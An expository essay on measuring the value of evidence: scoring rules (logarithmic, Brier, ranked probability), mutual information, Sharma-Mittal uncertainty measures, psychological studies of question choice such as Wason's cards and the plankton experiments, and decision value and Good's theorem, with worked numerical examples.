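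The same calculation works with other scoring rules. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) define the value of an observation as the expected improvement in the score from seeing it. They prove that this value equals Shannon's mutual information when the score is logarithmic. With the Brier score, the value is a different quantity.

### Roche and Shogenji's argument

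Roche and Shogenji start from the premise that more information puts us in a better position as knowers, other things being equal. They therefore reject the entropy drop, or reduction in uncertainty, because it is negative for the result that made five hypotheses equally probable. They also reject the log-ratio as a measure of reduced doubt about a hypothesis, because it is negative for the leading hypothesis.

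Roche and Shogenji acknowledge that this result has a positive log-ratio for each of the other four hypotheses. One could therefore defend the log-ratio as a measure of information about one hypothesis, not about the question. Measuring information about the question requires combining the five values, and averaging them with the new probabilities as weights gives the divergence.

The divergence fits the premise because any change in the probabilities counts as a gain. Other measures of distance also fit it, and they can rank experiments differently. Suppose the prior probability of infection is 0.5, and a doctor can choose between two tests. The conclusive test detects only 10% of infections but never gives a false positive. The weak test is positive for 62% of infected people and 38% of uninfected people.

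| Expected amount of change | Conclusive test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence (mutual information, in bits) | 0.052 | 0.042 |
| Sum of absolute changes in probability | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Sum of squared changes in probability | 0.026 | 0.029 |

The conclusive test is better by mutual information and worse by the other two measures. Roche and Shogenji think that the divergence isn't the most natural of the three. Suppose two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and a result swaps these probabilities. The first hypothesis contributes 0.8 × log₂ 4 = 1.6 bits to the divergence, but the second contributes 0.2 × log₂ ¼ = −0.4 bits, as though its change of 0.6 had brought the two sets of probabilities closer together.

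The negative term makes sense if we read the divergence as an expected gain in accuracy. The second hypothesis has a probability of 0.2, and if it is true, the new forecast's penalty is 2 bits higher than the old one's.

Switching from distance to accuracy doesn't settle the choice, because there are many scoring rules too. Roche and Shogenji therefore add two requirements that only the logarithmic score meets: the rule must be strictly proper, and the penalty must depend only on the probability the forecaster gave to the truth.

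### Strict propriety

A scoring rule is strictly proper if announcing the probabilities you actually believe gives you a lower expected penalty than announcing any others. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the computer scientist John McCarthy was the first to state the idea clearly, in 1956.

Roche and Shogenji give an example in which a forecaster can lower her expected penalty by exaggerating her confidence. She believes that two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and her penalty is 1 minus the probability she gives to the true one. If she reports her beliefs honestly, she expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If she instead claims to be certain of the first hypothesis, she expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

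Other rules have the opposite fault. The table shows the same forecaster's best announcement under three rules, where q is the probability she assigned to the true outcome.

| Penalty | Expected if she announces 0.8 | Best announcement | Expected if she makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − q | 0.32 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1/q | 2 | 0.667 | 1.8 |
| −log₂ q | 0.722 | 0.8 | 0.722 |

The penalty 1/q has another defect. An honest forecaster's expected penalty equals the number of hypotheses, whatever she believes, because each hypothesis contributes P(t) × 1/P(t) = 1. If we used this penalty to measure information, every experiment would have a value of zero.

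Roche and Shogenji, who credit the point to an anonymous referee, give a second reason for strict propriety, which applies even to a doctor who is only trying to learn something and has nobody to deceive. Keeping an old forecast after new evidence is mathematically the same as announcing a probability you no longer believe. Suppose a result lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.8. Under the penalty 1 − q, the doctor now expects 0.26 for her old forecast and 0.32 for her new one, so she seems to have lost accuracy by updating. Under the logarithmic penalty, she expects 0.786 bits for the old forecast and 0.722 for the new one, a gain of 0.064. Every result that changes the probabilities counts as a gain, as the premise requires, only if the rule is strictly proper.

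### Why only the logarithm is left

Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved that the logarithmic score is the only smooth, strictly proper scoring rule whose penalty depends solely on the probability given to the truth. He wanted a way to choose experiments when, as is usual, scientists have no clear idea of what their results will be worth. He treated the probabilities a scientist reports as the decision to be made, so choosing the experiment with the highest expected information becomes a special case of maximizing expected utility.

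The core of the proof is short. Let f(q) be the penalty when the forecaster gave the truth a probability of q, and let f′ be the slope of f. Suppose that she believes three hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and considers moving a tiny amount of probability from the second to the first in her announcement. Her expected penalty would change at the rate p₁f′(p₁) − p₂f′(p₂). If honesty is best, this rate must be zero, since otherwise she could do better by moving a little probability in one direction or the other. Therefore

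p₁ f′(p₁) = p₂ f′(p₂)

Because the third hypothesis can have whatever probability is left, p₁ and p₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. The equation can hold for all such pairs only if x f′(x) is the same for every x. The slope of f is then −k/x for some constant k, so f(x) must be −k log x plus a constant. The factor k sets the unit, and the added constant cancels when we subtract one penalty from another.

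The proof needs at least three hypotheses, a condition that *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) includes in its theorem. With only two, p₂ = 1 − p₁, so the equation just links each probability to its complement, and many functions satisfy it. One is the penalty (1 − q)², which is strictly proper for two hypotheses but not for three. Someone who believes that three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 expects a penalty of 0.406 if she announces those probabilities, but 0.4 if she announces 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

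### Whether only the truth's probability matters

The Brier score is strictly proper with any number of hypotheses. Bernardo's theorem does not apply to it because the score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the false hypotheses. Anyone who accepts the Brier score as a measure of accuracy can reject Roche and Shogenji's conclusion and still agree with everything they say about the value of information.

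MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil win. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazil win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss. Another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster gave the actual result a higher probability but has the worse Brier score, 0.405 against 0.38, because she put all the remaining probability on one wrong result. She did better by the logarithmic score, with 0.86 bits against 1. MacKay finds the Brier ranking "rather unfair", since it depends on the probabilities of things that didn't happen.

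Roche and Shogenji give a similar example, in which the forecaster with the better Brier score gave the truth 0.38 and two falsehoods 0.31 each, while the other gave the truth 0.4 and the falsehoods 0.05 and 0.55. The Brier ranking is easier to defend here than in the football example, because the second forecaster's favourite was false, whereas both football forecasters made Brazil the favourite. Roche and Shogenji reply that a forecast can be more misleading than another without being less accurate.

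These examples make it reasonable to count only the probability of the truth, but they don't prove that we must. According to *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011), Bernardo argued that we should judge a scientist's conclusions only by the probability they give to a small interval around the true value. A commentary with the same title as his paper, *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, accepts the condition as reasonable but says it is harder to motivate than strict propriety. Roche and Shogenji call it the default position and allow for exceptions, though they doubt there are many.

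Giving up the condition has disadvantages, including the loss of symmetry. A playing card's colour and its identity each give 1 bit of information about the other. Under the Brier score, however, learning the card improves the forecast of the colour by 0.5, while learning the colour improves the forecast of the card by only 0.019.

The Brier score also isn't additive. If you give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each on two coin tosses, your Brier penalty is 0.5 for each toss, or 1 in total. If you treat the two tosses as one question with four possible answers, the penalty is 0.75. The logarithmic penalty is 2 bits either way. According to MacKay, the logarithmic score is the only one that doesn't depend on whether independent events are graded separately or together.

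Under the logarithmic score, a single forecast of zero for something that happens makes the average penalty infinite. Limiting the penalty solves this but makes the rule improper, as *AlphaBet* (2026) shows in a study of training language models to forecast events. Suppose we treat every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.0005 will receive the same penalty if it occurs, about 10 bits, whether she announces 0.0005 or zero. If it doesn't occur, her penalty is slightly lower if she announced zero. Announcing zero therefore lowers her expected penalty, even though she doesn't believe the event is impossible.

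### Questions with two answers

Roche and Shogenji concede that their argument doesn't single out mutual information when there are only two hypotheses. The probability q of the true hypothesis then fixes the probability of the false one, so the Brier score, 2(1 − q)², also depends only on q.

This is a large concession, because many questions are of this kind, such as whether a patient is infected or a suspect is guilty. The choice of scoring rule can also change which test a doctor should choose. The expected gain in the Brier score is the expected sum of squared changes in probability, so the earlier table gives it for the conclusive and weak tests. A doctor who grades her forecasts by the Brier score should prefer the weak test, which has a gain of 0.029, against 0.026 for the conclusive test. If she uses the logarithmic score, she should prefer the conclusive test. Both rules are strictly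 proper, and neither gives a better score to a forecast that assigned the truth a lower probability.

The two rules differ in how they treat forecasts close to certainty. If a doctor lowers the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 0.1%, the Brier score hardly changes, whether or not the hypothesis is true. On the logarithmic scale, the penalty rises by 3.3 bits if the hypothesis is true. A test that sometimes gives certainty therefore has a higher value on that scale.

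A doctor can still have a reason to prefer the logarithm for yes/no questions. If she will later want to know which strain the patient has, or will combine the answer with answers to other questions, she needs a rule that also works for larger sets of hypotheses. Roche and Shogenji mention this difficulty but note that it may not matter in some contexts. In those contexts, using mutual information means choosing how much to value near-certainty, and the idea of accuracy alone can't justify that choice.

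Waghmare and Ziegel point out that every proper scoring rule favours the forecaster with the true probabilities in the long run, but that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently however many forecasts we compare.

### Near misses

Roche and Shogenji describe a case in which they think no scoring rule is appropriate. Someone is unsure when President Kennedy died and gives 1961 a probability of 0.7, 1962 and 1963 0.1 each, and all other years combined 0.1. New evidence then swaps the probabilities of 1961 and 1962. Kennedy died in 1963, so the person has moved closer to the truth in one sense, since most of the probability is now on a year that is off by one instead of two. But the truth still has a probability of 0.1, so the logarithmic penalty is 3.32 bits before and after. The Brier penalty doesn't change either, because it doesn't depend on which false year has the 0.7.

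Roche and Shogenji are right that we shouldn't use mutual information with the year as the target when closeness to the truth matters. But their reason, that scoring rules depend only on which hypotheses are true and which are false, isn't true of all scoring rules. The ranked probability score is strictly proper and also gives credit for near misses. It splits the question into a series of yes/no questions, such as whether Kennedy had died by the end of 1961 and whether he had died by the end of 1962, and adds up the squared errors in the answers.

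To apply this to the example, suppose that the 0.1 for other years all belongs to 1964.

| Had he died by the end of | Truth | Probability before | Probability after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | No | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 1962 | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1963 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | | 1.14 | 0.66 |

The penalty falls by almost half. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a continuous version for quantities such as temperature and report that meteorologists use it more than any other scoring rule for numerical forecasts.

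The same method works with the logarithmic score. If we replace the target "which year?" with these yes/no questions and add up the evidence's mutual information with each, evidence that distinguishes distant years counts for more than evidence that distinguishes neighbouring ones. But the sum no longer measures uncertainty about the year, and it can exceed the year's entropy.

### Results that mislead

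Mutual information measures the expected gain in accuracy, but the gain for a particular person can be negative. If a person in the screening programme tests positive but is uninfected, the doctor's penalty rises from 0.014 to 0.064 bits. If the person is infected, it falls from 6.64 to 4.52 bits. Few people who test positive are infected, but their gains are large enough to make the average positive.

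In Benish's example, a woman's chance of cancer goes from 5% to 30% after a screening test, and then to 1% after a more accurate one. This shows how the same result can improve one person's forecast and worsen another's. The table gives the logarithmic penalty for each forecast, in bits. The last column is the expected penalty, using the final 1% probability of cancer to weight the other two.

| Forecast | Penalty if she has no cancer | Penalty if she has cancer | Expected penalty |
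|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, before testing | 0.074 | 4.322 | 0.117 |
| 30%, after screening | 0.515 | 1.737 | 0.527 |
| 1%, after the second test | 0.014 | 6.644 | 0.081 |

The last column rises by 0.410 bits and then falls by 0.446, which matches Benish's values of −0.410 and +0.446. Of every 100 women with both results, 99 don't have cancer, and the screening test made the forecast worse for them. For the one with cancer, screening improved the forecast by 2.585 bits, and the second test, though generally more accurate, then made it worse by 4.907 bits.

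Neither the doctor nor the patient can tell at the time which case they are in. After the screening test, the doctor should expect to have gained 0.467 bits, because she gains 2.585 bits for the 30% of women with that result who have cancer and loses 0.441 bits for the 70% who don't.

### Confident error

Enßlin (2025) objects in *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* that the divergence is positive even when someone becomes very sure of something false. Suppose Alice knows a coin has landed heads, and Bob gives heads and tails equal probability. If Alice convinces Bob that it landed tails, the divergence between his new and old probabilities is 1 bit, the same as if she had convinced him that it landed heads.

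Enßlin's alternative compares Bob's beliefs with a better-informed set of beliefs, here Alice's. The achieved information gain is the divergence of her probabilities from Bob's old ones, minus the divergence of her probabilities from his new ones. It is positive if he has moved towards her beliefs and negative if he has moved away. If Alice only makes Bob 90% sure of tails, the divergence of his new beliefs from his old ones is 0.531 bits, but his achieved gain is −2.32 bits. If she makes him certain, the achieved gain is minus infinity, because no later evidence could correct him by Bayes' rule. The formula is the same as Good's trientropy, which Benish uses for the screening test.

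The objection is a sound criticism of using the divergence to grade what someone has learned. Bob can't use the alternative measure in place of the divergence, though, because he would need to know what Alice knows to calculate it. If his probabilities are already the best available, the two measures are equal.

Mutual information takes misleading results into account, as long as the probabilities used to calculate it are correct. In the joint form for the infection test, infected people who test negative contributed −0.109 bits and uninfected people who test positive contributed −0.146 bits. Each figure is the loss of accuracy from that kind of error, weighted by how often it happens. The total of 0.397 bits already includes both losses.

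Mutual information can overstate the gain in accuracy when the probabilities are wrong. Sewell (2024), in *Assessment of the quality of a prediction*, considers an algorithm that always predicts the wrong side of a coin. It has 1 bit of mutual information with the toss, because anyone who knows it is always wrong can bet on the opposite side. To score the predictions as given, Sewell uses the "apparent Shannon information", which replaces the correct posterior in the formula for mutual information with the probability the algorithm gives. This is the average improvement in the logarithmic score over the prior. It never exceeds the mutual information, and equals it if the algorithm gives the correct posteriors. It is minus infinity for the coin algorithm if that algorithm is always certain of its predictions.

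Suppose the laboratory swaps the labels on the infection test as before, but doesn't tell the doctor, whose prior is 0.5. She raises the probability of infection to 0.818 when she should lower it to 0.111, and vice versa. Her average logarithmic penalty is 1.44 bits higher than it would be without the test. Once someone tells her about the swap, she can gain the full 0.397 bits from the same results.

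## Other measures of uncertainty, and how people choose questions

Mutual information is the expected reduction in Shannon entropy, but we can also calculate the expected reduction in any other measure of uncertainty. Two measures can rank the same two tests differently by usefulness. Psychologists have used such cases to work out what people are trying to achieve when they choose a question.

### Three other measures

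Quadratic entropy is 1 − Σ P(t)², the chance that two independent draws from the probabilities would give different hypotheses. Ecologists use it to measure species diversity. It is also the Brier penalty you expect your own forecast to receive, so the amount by which you expect evidence to reduce it is the expected improvement in your Brier score.

Hartley entropy is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses that are still possible, however improbable. Error entropy is 1 − max P(t), the chance that your best guess is wrong. Psychologists call the expected reduction in error entropy "probability gain", because it is the expected increase in the chance that your best guess is right.

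Crupi and colleagues compare two cases in which a doctor doesn't know which of three viruses caused an infection. The viruses' probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 in the first case, and 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 in the second. Which case leaves the doctor more uncertain depends on the measure of uncertainty.

| Measure | Order | Degree | Uncertainty at 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | Uncertainty at 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 |
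|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartley (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Shannon (bits) | 1 | 1 | 1.121 | 1.181 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 2 | 0.519 | 0.465 |
| Error | infinite | 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

If the doctor had to name the virus immediately, she would be more likely to be wrong in the first case. But in that case she has almost ruled out one of the viruses, while in the second she still has to take all three seriously.

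### A family with two parameters

All four measures belong to a family that Sharma and Mittal published in 1975. Each member has an order r and a degree d:

H(T) = [1 − (Σ P(t)^r)^((d−1)/(r−1))] / (d − 1)

When r and d both equal 2, the formula simplifies to quadratic entropy. The formula is undefined when r or d is exactly 1, but it has a limit as they approach 1. When both approach 1, the limit is Shannon entropy, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2.

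The order controls how much improbable hypotheses count. At order 0, a virus with a probability of 2% counts as much as one with 49%. As the order rises, the 2% virus counts for less, and at order infinity only the most probable virus matters. This is why the ranking of the doctor's two situations flips between order 1 and order 2.

If the order stays the same, changing the degree never changes which of two situations is more uncertain, but it does change the value of tests. Crupi and colleagues give the example of learning the suit of a card drawn from a pack of 52. This settles the question if you want to know the suit, but leaves 13 possibilities if you want to know the card. Shannon's measure, which has degree 1, gives a gain of 2 bits in both cases. Quadratic entropy, which has degree 2, gives a gain of 0.75 for the suit and only 0.058 for the card. At order 0 and degree 0, uncertainty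 is the number of remaining hypotheses minus one, so the gain is 3 for the suit and 39 for the card.

Crupi and Tentori have used cases like this to argue for a degree above 1, since a test that settles a question seems more valuable than one that doesn't. But Shannon's measure can also express the difference if we use it to calculate the share of uncertainty removed. Learning the suit removes all of the uncertainty about the suit and 35% of the uncertainty about the card.

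### Concave measures

A measure of uncertainty is concave if its graph bulges upwards or is straight, and never sags. For any concave measure, the average of its values at several points is at most its value at the average of those points. The posteriors average to the prior, so

Σ P(e) H(T|e) ≤ H(T)

The expected reduction therefore can't be negative. Shannon entropy is only one example, and the argument doesn't use logarithms at all.

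Conversely, if no test increases a measure of uncertainty on average, the measure must be concave. For any set of posteriors that average to the prior, some possible test produces them. So if the measure's graph falls below the straight line between two of its points, we can choose those points as the posteriors and a prior between them where the graph is below the line. The test that produces those posteriors will increase uncertainty on average.

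Members of the Sharma-Mittal family are concave when d is at least 2 − 1/r. All four measures in the table meet this condition, but a measure of order 20 and degree 0 that Crupi and colleagues also consider does not. Suppose that three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17, and that a test has a 49% chance of proving the first and otherwise leaves all three equally probable. By the measure of order 20 and degree 0, uncertainty is 0.55 before the test and 1.02 on average after it, so someone who used this measure would prefer not to see the result. By Shannon's measure, the test reduces uncertainty by 0.46 bits on average.

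Meder, Crupi and Nelson (2022), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, suggest that such measures could model deliberate ignorance, as when people choose not to learn whether they carry a gene for a disease. But people who refuse a genetic test usually dread the news, which gives them a reason to avoid the answer even if it would reduce their uncertainty. We can therefore explain their choice without an unusual measure of uncertainty.

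If a measure of uncertainty is concave, the expected value of evidence is never negative, but it can be zero even when the evidence is relevant. The expected reduction in Hartley entropy is zero unless some result would rule out a hypothesis completely, and probability gain is zero unless some result would change your best guess. The expected reduction in quadratic entropy, like mutual information, is zero only if the evidence is independent of the target.

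### What is special about Shannon's measure

People often cite additivity as an advantage of Shannon entropy, but there are two kinds, and one of them, additivity over successive tests, holds for every measure in the family. The reduction in uncertainty expected from two tests together equals the reduction expected from the first plus the further reduction expected from the second, because the uncertainty after the first test cancels out.

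The other kind concerns independent questions. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient is infected and also how a coin in the next room landed. If the prior is 0.5, the infection test still provides 0.397 bits about this combined target, but its probability gain falls from 0.35 to 0.175 because the doctor also has to guess the coin. Only measures of degree 1 are unaffected by adding the coin.

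Symmetry is more distinctive. Suppose that E is a coarser description of T, as a card's colour is of the card. Learning T then removes all of the uncertainty about E, which is H(E). Learning E reduces the uncertainty about T by H(T) minus the average uncertainty that remains. If the two reductions are equal, then

H(T) = H(E) + Σ P(e) H(T|e)

Shannon entropy is the only continuous measure that obeys the chain rule, apart from a constant factor, so no other continuous measure has a symmetric expected reduction. This result doesn't cover Hartley entropy, which isn't continuous because it counts a hypothesis fully until its probability reaches zero, but its expected reduction isn't symmetric either. If three hypotheses have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, learning whether the first is true reduces the Hartley entropy of "which hypothesis is true?" by 1.085 bits on average. Learning which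 hypothesis is true reduces the Hartley entropy of "is it the first?" by 1 bit.

Someone who switches to another measure therefore loses the shortcut of calculating a question's value from the uncertainty about its answer.

### Two questions about a species

Meder and colleagues illustrate the disagreement between measures with an animal that could belong to either of two species. Species A has a prior probability of 70% and species B 30%. You can look at the animal's claw or its eye, but not both. Dark claws occur in 41% of species A and 93% of species B, and yellow eyes occur in 3% of species A and 30% of species B. We expect the following numbers among 1,000 animals.

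| What you see | Species A | Species B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark claw | 287 | 279 | 0.51 |
| Light claw | 413 | 21 | 0.95 |
| Yellow eye | 21 | 90 | 0.19 |
| Black eye | 679 | 210 | 0.76 |

Without looking, your best guess is A, which is right for 700 of the 1,000 animals. If you look at the claw, your best guess is still A whatever you see, so you are still right 700 times. If you look at the eye, your best guess is B when it is yellow and A when it is black, and you are right 90 + 679 = 769 times.

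| Expected reduction | Claw | Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (bits) | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Quadratic entropy | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| Error entropy (probability gain) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Hartley entropy (bits) | 0 | 0 |

The claw is the better choice by Shannon's measure because a light claw is common and makes you 95% sure of the species. But you would have guessed that species anyway, whereas a yellow eye, though rare, changes your guess.

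The graphs show why the order reverses. For two hypotheses, the graph of error entropy is two straight lines that peak where they meet, at a probability of 0.5. The two posteriors for the claw, 0.51 and 0.95, are on the same side of the peak. On a straight line, the average height at the posteriors equals the height at the prior, so the gain is zero. The posteriors for the eye, 0.19 and 0.76, are on opposite sides, so its gain is positive. The Shannon curve has no straight sections, so any spread in the posteriors has some value, and the claw spreads them more on average.

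### Wason's four cards

In 1966, the psychologist Peter Wason introduced what became the most widely studied experiment on how people search for evidence. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. They must choose which cards to turn over to find out whether a rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

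Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Wason thought an observation was useful if it could refute the hypothesis. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the right cards to turn over are E and 7. In the experiments that Oaksford and Chater pooled in 1994, 89% of participants chose the E, 62% the 4, 25% the 7 and 16% the K. Most chose the 4, which couldn't refute the rule, and most left out the 7.

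Oaksford and Chater explained these choices as a search for information. In their model, a person treats the four cards as a sample from a larger pack and compares the hypothesis that the rule holds with the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated. Crupi and colleagues use a 2003 version of the model, in which the two hypotheses are equally likely, 22% of cards have a vowel and 27% have an even number.

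Suppose you turn over the E. If the rule holds, you are certain to find an even number, and if it doesn't, you have a 27% chance of finding one. The probability of finding an odd number, which would refute the rule, is 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365. An even number would raise the probability of the rule from 0.5 to 0.79. The expected information is 0.53 bits. The same calculation for the other cards gives the following values.

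| Card | Chosen by | Expected information (bits) | Probability gain | Chance of ruling out a hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 89% | 0.53 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 62% | 0.27 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.12 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| K | 16% | 0.06 | 0.103 | 0 |

Expected information ranks the four cards in exactly the order of their popularity. Probability gain does too, and Crupi and colleagues find the same for quadratic entropy and a wide range of other measures in the family. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which of these measures people use.

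Hartley entropy also gives Wason's answer. With only two hypotheses, the last column of the table is the expected reduction in Hartley entropy, which is positive only for the E and the 7. Unlike Wason's analysis, this measure also ranks the E above the 7. If the rule allows even a few exceptions, however, no card can rule out either hypothesis, so all four have a value of zero.

The model's success depends on the assumption that vowels and even numbers are rare. If half of the cards had a vowel and 60% had an even number, the 7 would be the most informative card with 0.31 bits, followed by the E with 0.24, the K with 0.12 and the 4 with 0.09. The assumption is reasonable for everyday rules such as "if there is smoke, there is fire", because most things aren't smoking or on fire. It is harder to defend for even numbers. Participants might be applying a habit that works elsewhere, but the choice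 frequencies alone aren't enough to establish this.

### Learning the odds and reading them

Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience matters*, designed an experiment to distinguish between the measures. They had a computer search for probabilities at which two measures differed strongly on which feature of an animal was more useful to see. They then taught these probabilities to 129 students, who classified pictures of plankton into two species and learned after each guess whether it was right. The median student needed between 690 and 1,082 trials, depending on the condition, and 113 students reached the required standard. In the next phase, the students classified plankton in 101 trials, but could uncover only one feature, the eye or the claw, in each.

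In one condition, 70% of the plankton belonged to species A. One feature had a form that occurred in 24% of species B and never in A. The other had a form that occurred in 57% of species A and never in B. Looking at the first feature had a probability gain of 0.072 and provided 0.135 bits. Looking at the second had no probability gain but provided 0.280 bits. Of the students, 82% mostly looked at the feature with the higher probability gain, and the median student did so in 97% of trials. In a second condition with similar odds, 82% of students did the same.

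A later experiment offered two features with the same probability gain, but one provided 0.31 bits and the other 0.19. Only 12 of 22 students preferred the more informative one. In another condition, however, 6 of 20 students preferred the feature with less probability gain, which provided more information and a chance of certainty.

Nelson and colleagues then gave the students from the first experiment the same odds in words, in a story about species of invisible aliens. Among these students and another group who saw only the written version, 27% of participants in the first condition and 30% in the second preferred the feature with the higher probability gain. A student's choice in one task didn't predict her choice in the other.

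Wu, Meder and colleagues (2017), in *Asking better questions*, used 14 presentation formats, including percentages, frequencies and graphics. The claw and eye example comes from this work. According to Meder and colleagues, the share of people whose choices agreed with probability gain ranged from about 20% to about 90%, depending on the format. Random choice would give 50%. When the odds appeared as ordinary probabilities, most people chose the claw.

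They may not have been reducing entropy. The simple method of choosing the feature whose frequencies differ most between the species also selects the claw, because the difference is 93 − 41 = 52 percentage points for the claw and 30 − 3 = 27 for the eye. Meder and colleagues report that people sometimes use this method when they read probabilities as words and numbers. But it ignores the prior, and someone with a thousand trials of experience would have trouble doing that.

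The plankton result also has a simple explanation. The students had spent up to two hours trying to guess species correctly, and each click in the second phase led straight to another guess. Probability gain is the right measure for someone whose only aim is to get the next guess right. The experiment shows that people with enough practice pursue that aim effectively, but not that they would use the same measure when they have no guess to make.

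### Twenty questions and children

In a version of twenty questions, players see 20 faces and try to identify the target face with as few yes/no questions as possible. "Does the person have a beard?" provides 1 bit if ten of the faces have beards, and "Is it Tom?" provides 0.29 bits. The two questions have the same probability gain, because each raises the chance that a guess is right from 1/20 to 2/20 on average.

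People prefer questions that divide the faces roughly in half. Shannon's measure explains this preference, but probability gain doesn't. People don't need to calculate entropy to choose this way. Meder and colleagues point out that when all the possibilities are equally likely, ranking questions by how evenly they divide the remaining possibilities always gives the same order as ranking them by expected information.

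Young children often ask about one possibility at a time, such as "Is it the tiger?", and their questions become more informative between the ages of five and ten. Both children and adults are better at picking a good question from a list than at thinking of one. Neither group plans ahead well. In one game with 12 monsters, questions about colour and shape each provided 0.81 bits, but starting with colour made the later questions more informative. Meder and colleagues report that children and adults were very little influenced by this difference.

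Liquin, Rhodes and Gureckis (2025), in *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, investigated where questions come from. They showed 5- to 10-year-olds and adults three partly hidden monsters, each with a square or round head and one, two or three legs. Each participant could ask one question with a one-word answer. If the three numbers of legs are equally likely, "How many legs does the red monster have?" provides 1.58 bits of information when the monster's legs are hidden and none when they are visible.

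In their second study, Liquin and colleagues exposed some participants to another person's question and checked whether they later asked it about new monsters or built new questions from its parts. Children and adults did both, and children did so more often in some cases. Both groups reused a question more when it was informative about the monsters in front of them, but how informative it had been before made no detectable difference. This suggests that people start with questions they remember and take some account of how useful each would be now, rather than searching every possible question for the most informative one.

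### What behaviour can show about a norm

Probability gain fits the plankton experiments but not the game with faces, and expected information fits the game but not the plankton. Crupi and colleagues found that a measure of order 10 and degree 1.9 fits both, as well as Wason's cards. This measure is close to error entropy but gives a little weight to the less probable hypotheses. For experiments that present the odds in words, they found that other measures in the family fit better, including Shannon entropy and some that put a high value on near-certainty.

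This is useful for predicting what people will ask, but it is weak evidence about what they should ask. The family has two adjustable parameters, and the plankton data consist of eight choices between two features, each made by 9 to 29 people. Many patterns of choice would match some member of the family. A match shows that people choose as if they valued that kind of certainty, but we would still need a reason to value it.

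The results on presentation are a more direct obstacle to deriving a norm from behaviour. Every measure in the family depends only on the probabilities, so its ranking of the questions is the same whether people read the odds as percentages or see them in a picture. If most people choose the eye in one format and the claw in another, the majority choice in one of the formats goes against any measure that ranks one feature above the other.

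People's behaviour can still reveal a consideration that a norm has left out. Crupi and colleagues describe a 1988 study in which Baron, Beattie and Hershey gave participants three possible diseases, with probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. One test had a 32% chance of proving that the patient had the first disease, and otherwise left it the most likely at 0.47. Another test was irrelevant. Neither could change the best guess, so both had a probability gain of zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants gave the first test an average rating of 0.48 and the irrelevant one 0.09.

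Baron and his colleagues called this preference for the first test "information bias". By Shannon's measure it isn't a bias, because the first test provides 0.26 bits and the irrelevant test provides none. We can't tell from the ratings which view is right, but the participants had a point, because the first test gives the doctor a 32% chance of becoming certain, which may let her stop testing. If she can't do any more tests and will treat the first disease whatever the result, that certainty won't help the patient.

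## Information and usefulness for decisions

A test can provide a lot of information and still be useless to a doctor who will prescribe the same treatment whatever the result. To measure its usefulness, we need to know which actions she can take and how good each one is under each hypothesis. The decision value of an observation is the pay-off she should expect if she acts after seeing the result, minus the pay-off she should expect if she acts now:

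V(E) = Σ P(e) maxₐ Σ P(t|e) u(a,t) − maxₐ Σ P(t) u(a,t)

Here u(a,t) is the pay-off of action a if hypothesis t is true, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest expected pay-off.

Suppose the prior probability of infection is 0.5, an untreated infection causes a loss of 40 points, and treatment always works but causes a loss of 10 points through side effects. The average loss is 10 points if everyone is treated and 20 if nobody is, so without a test the doctor should treat. With the infection test, she should still treat after a positive result. After a negative result, the probability of infection is 0.111, so the expected loss without treatment is only 4.4 points. The test reduces the overall expected loss from 10 points to 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 4.4 = 7.5, so its decision value is 2.5 points.

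Now suppose the loss from an untreated infection is 100 points. Leaving a patient untreated after a negative result would then mean an average loss of 11.1 points, so the doctor should treat the patient whatever the result. The test still provides 0.397 bits of information, but its decision value is zero.

The doctor should treat when the probability of infection is above the cost of treatment divided by the cost of an untreated infection. This threshold is 0.25 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. The test can help her only if the threshold is between the two posteriors, 0.111 and 0.818. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, give the example of a threshold of 0.5. News that raises a probability from 0.49 to 0.9 is then worth much more than news that raises it from 0.51 to 0.9, because the second doesn't change what the person does.

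### Why free evidence can't hurt

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a free observation never has negative decision value for a rational person. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof. The doctor could always ignore the result and do what she would have done without it, which has the same expected pay-off as acting immediately because the posteriors average back to the prior. Choosing the best action for each result gives an expected pay-off at least as high. The value is zero only if one action remains a best choice after every possible result.

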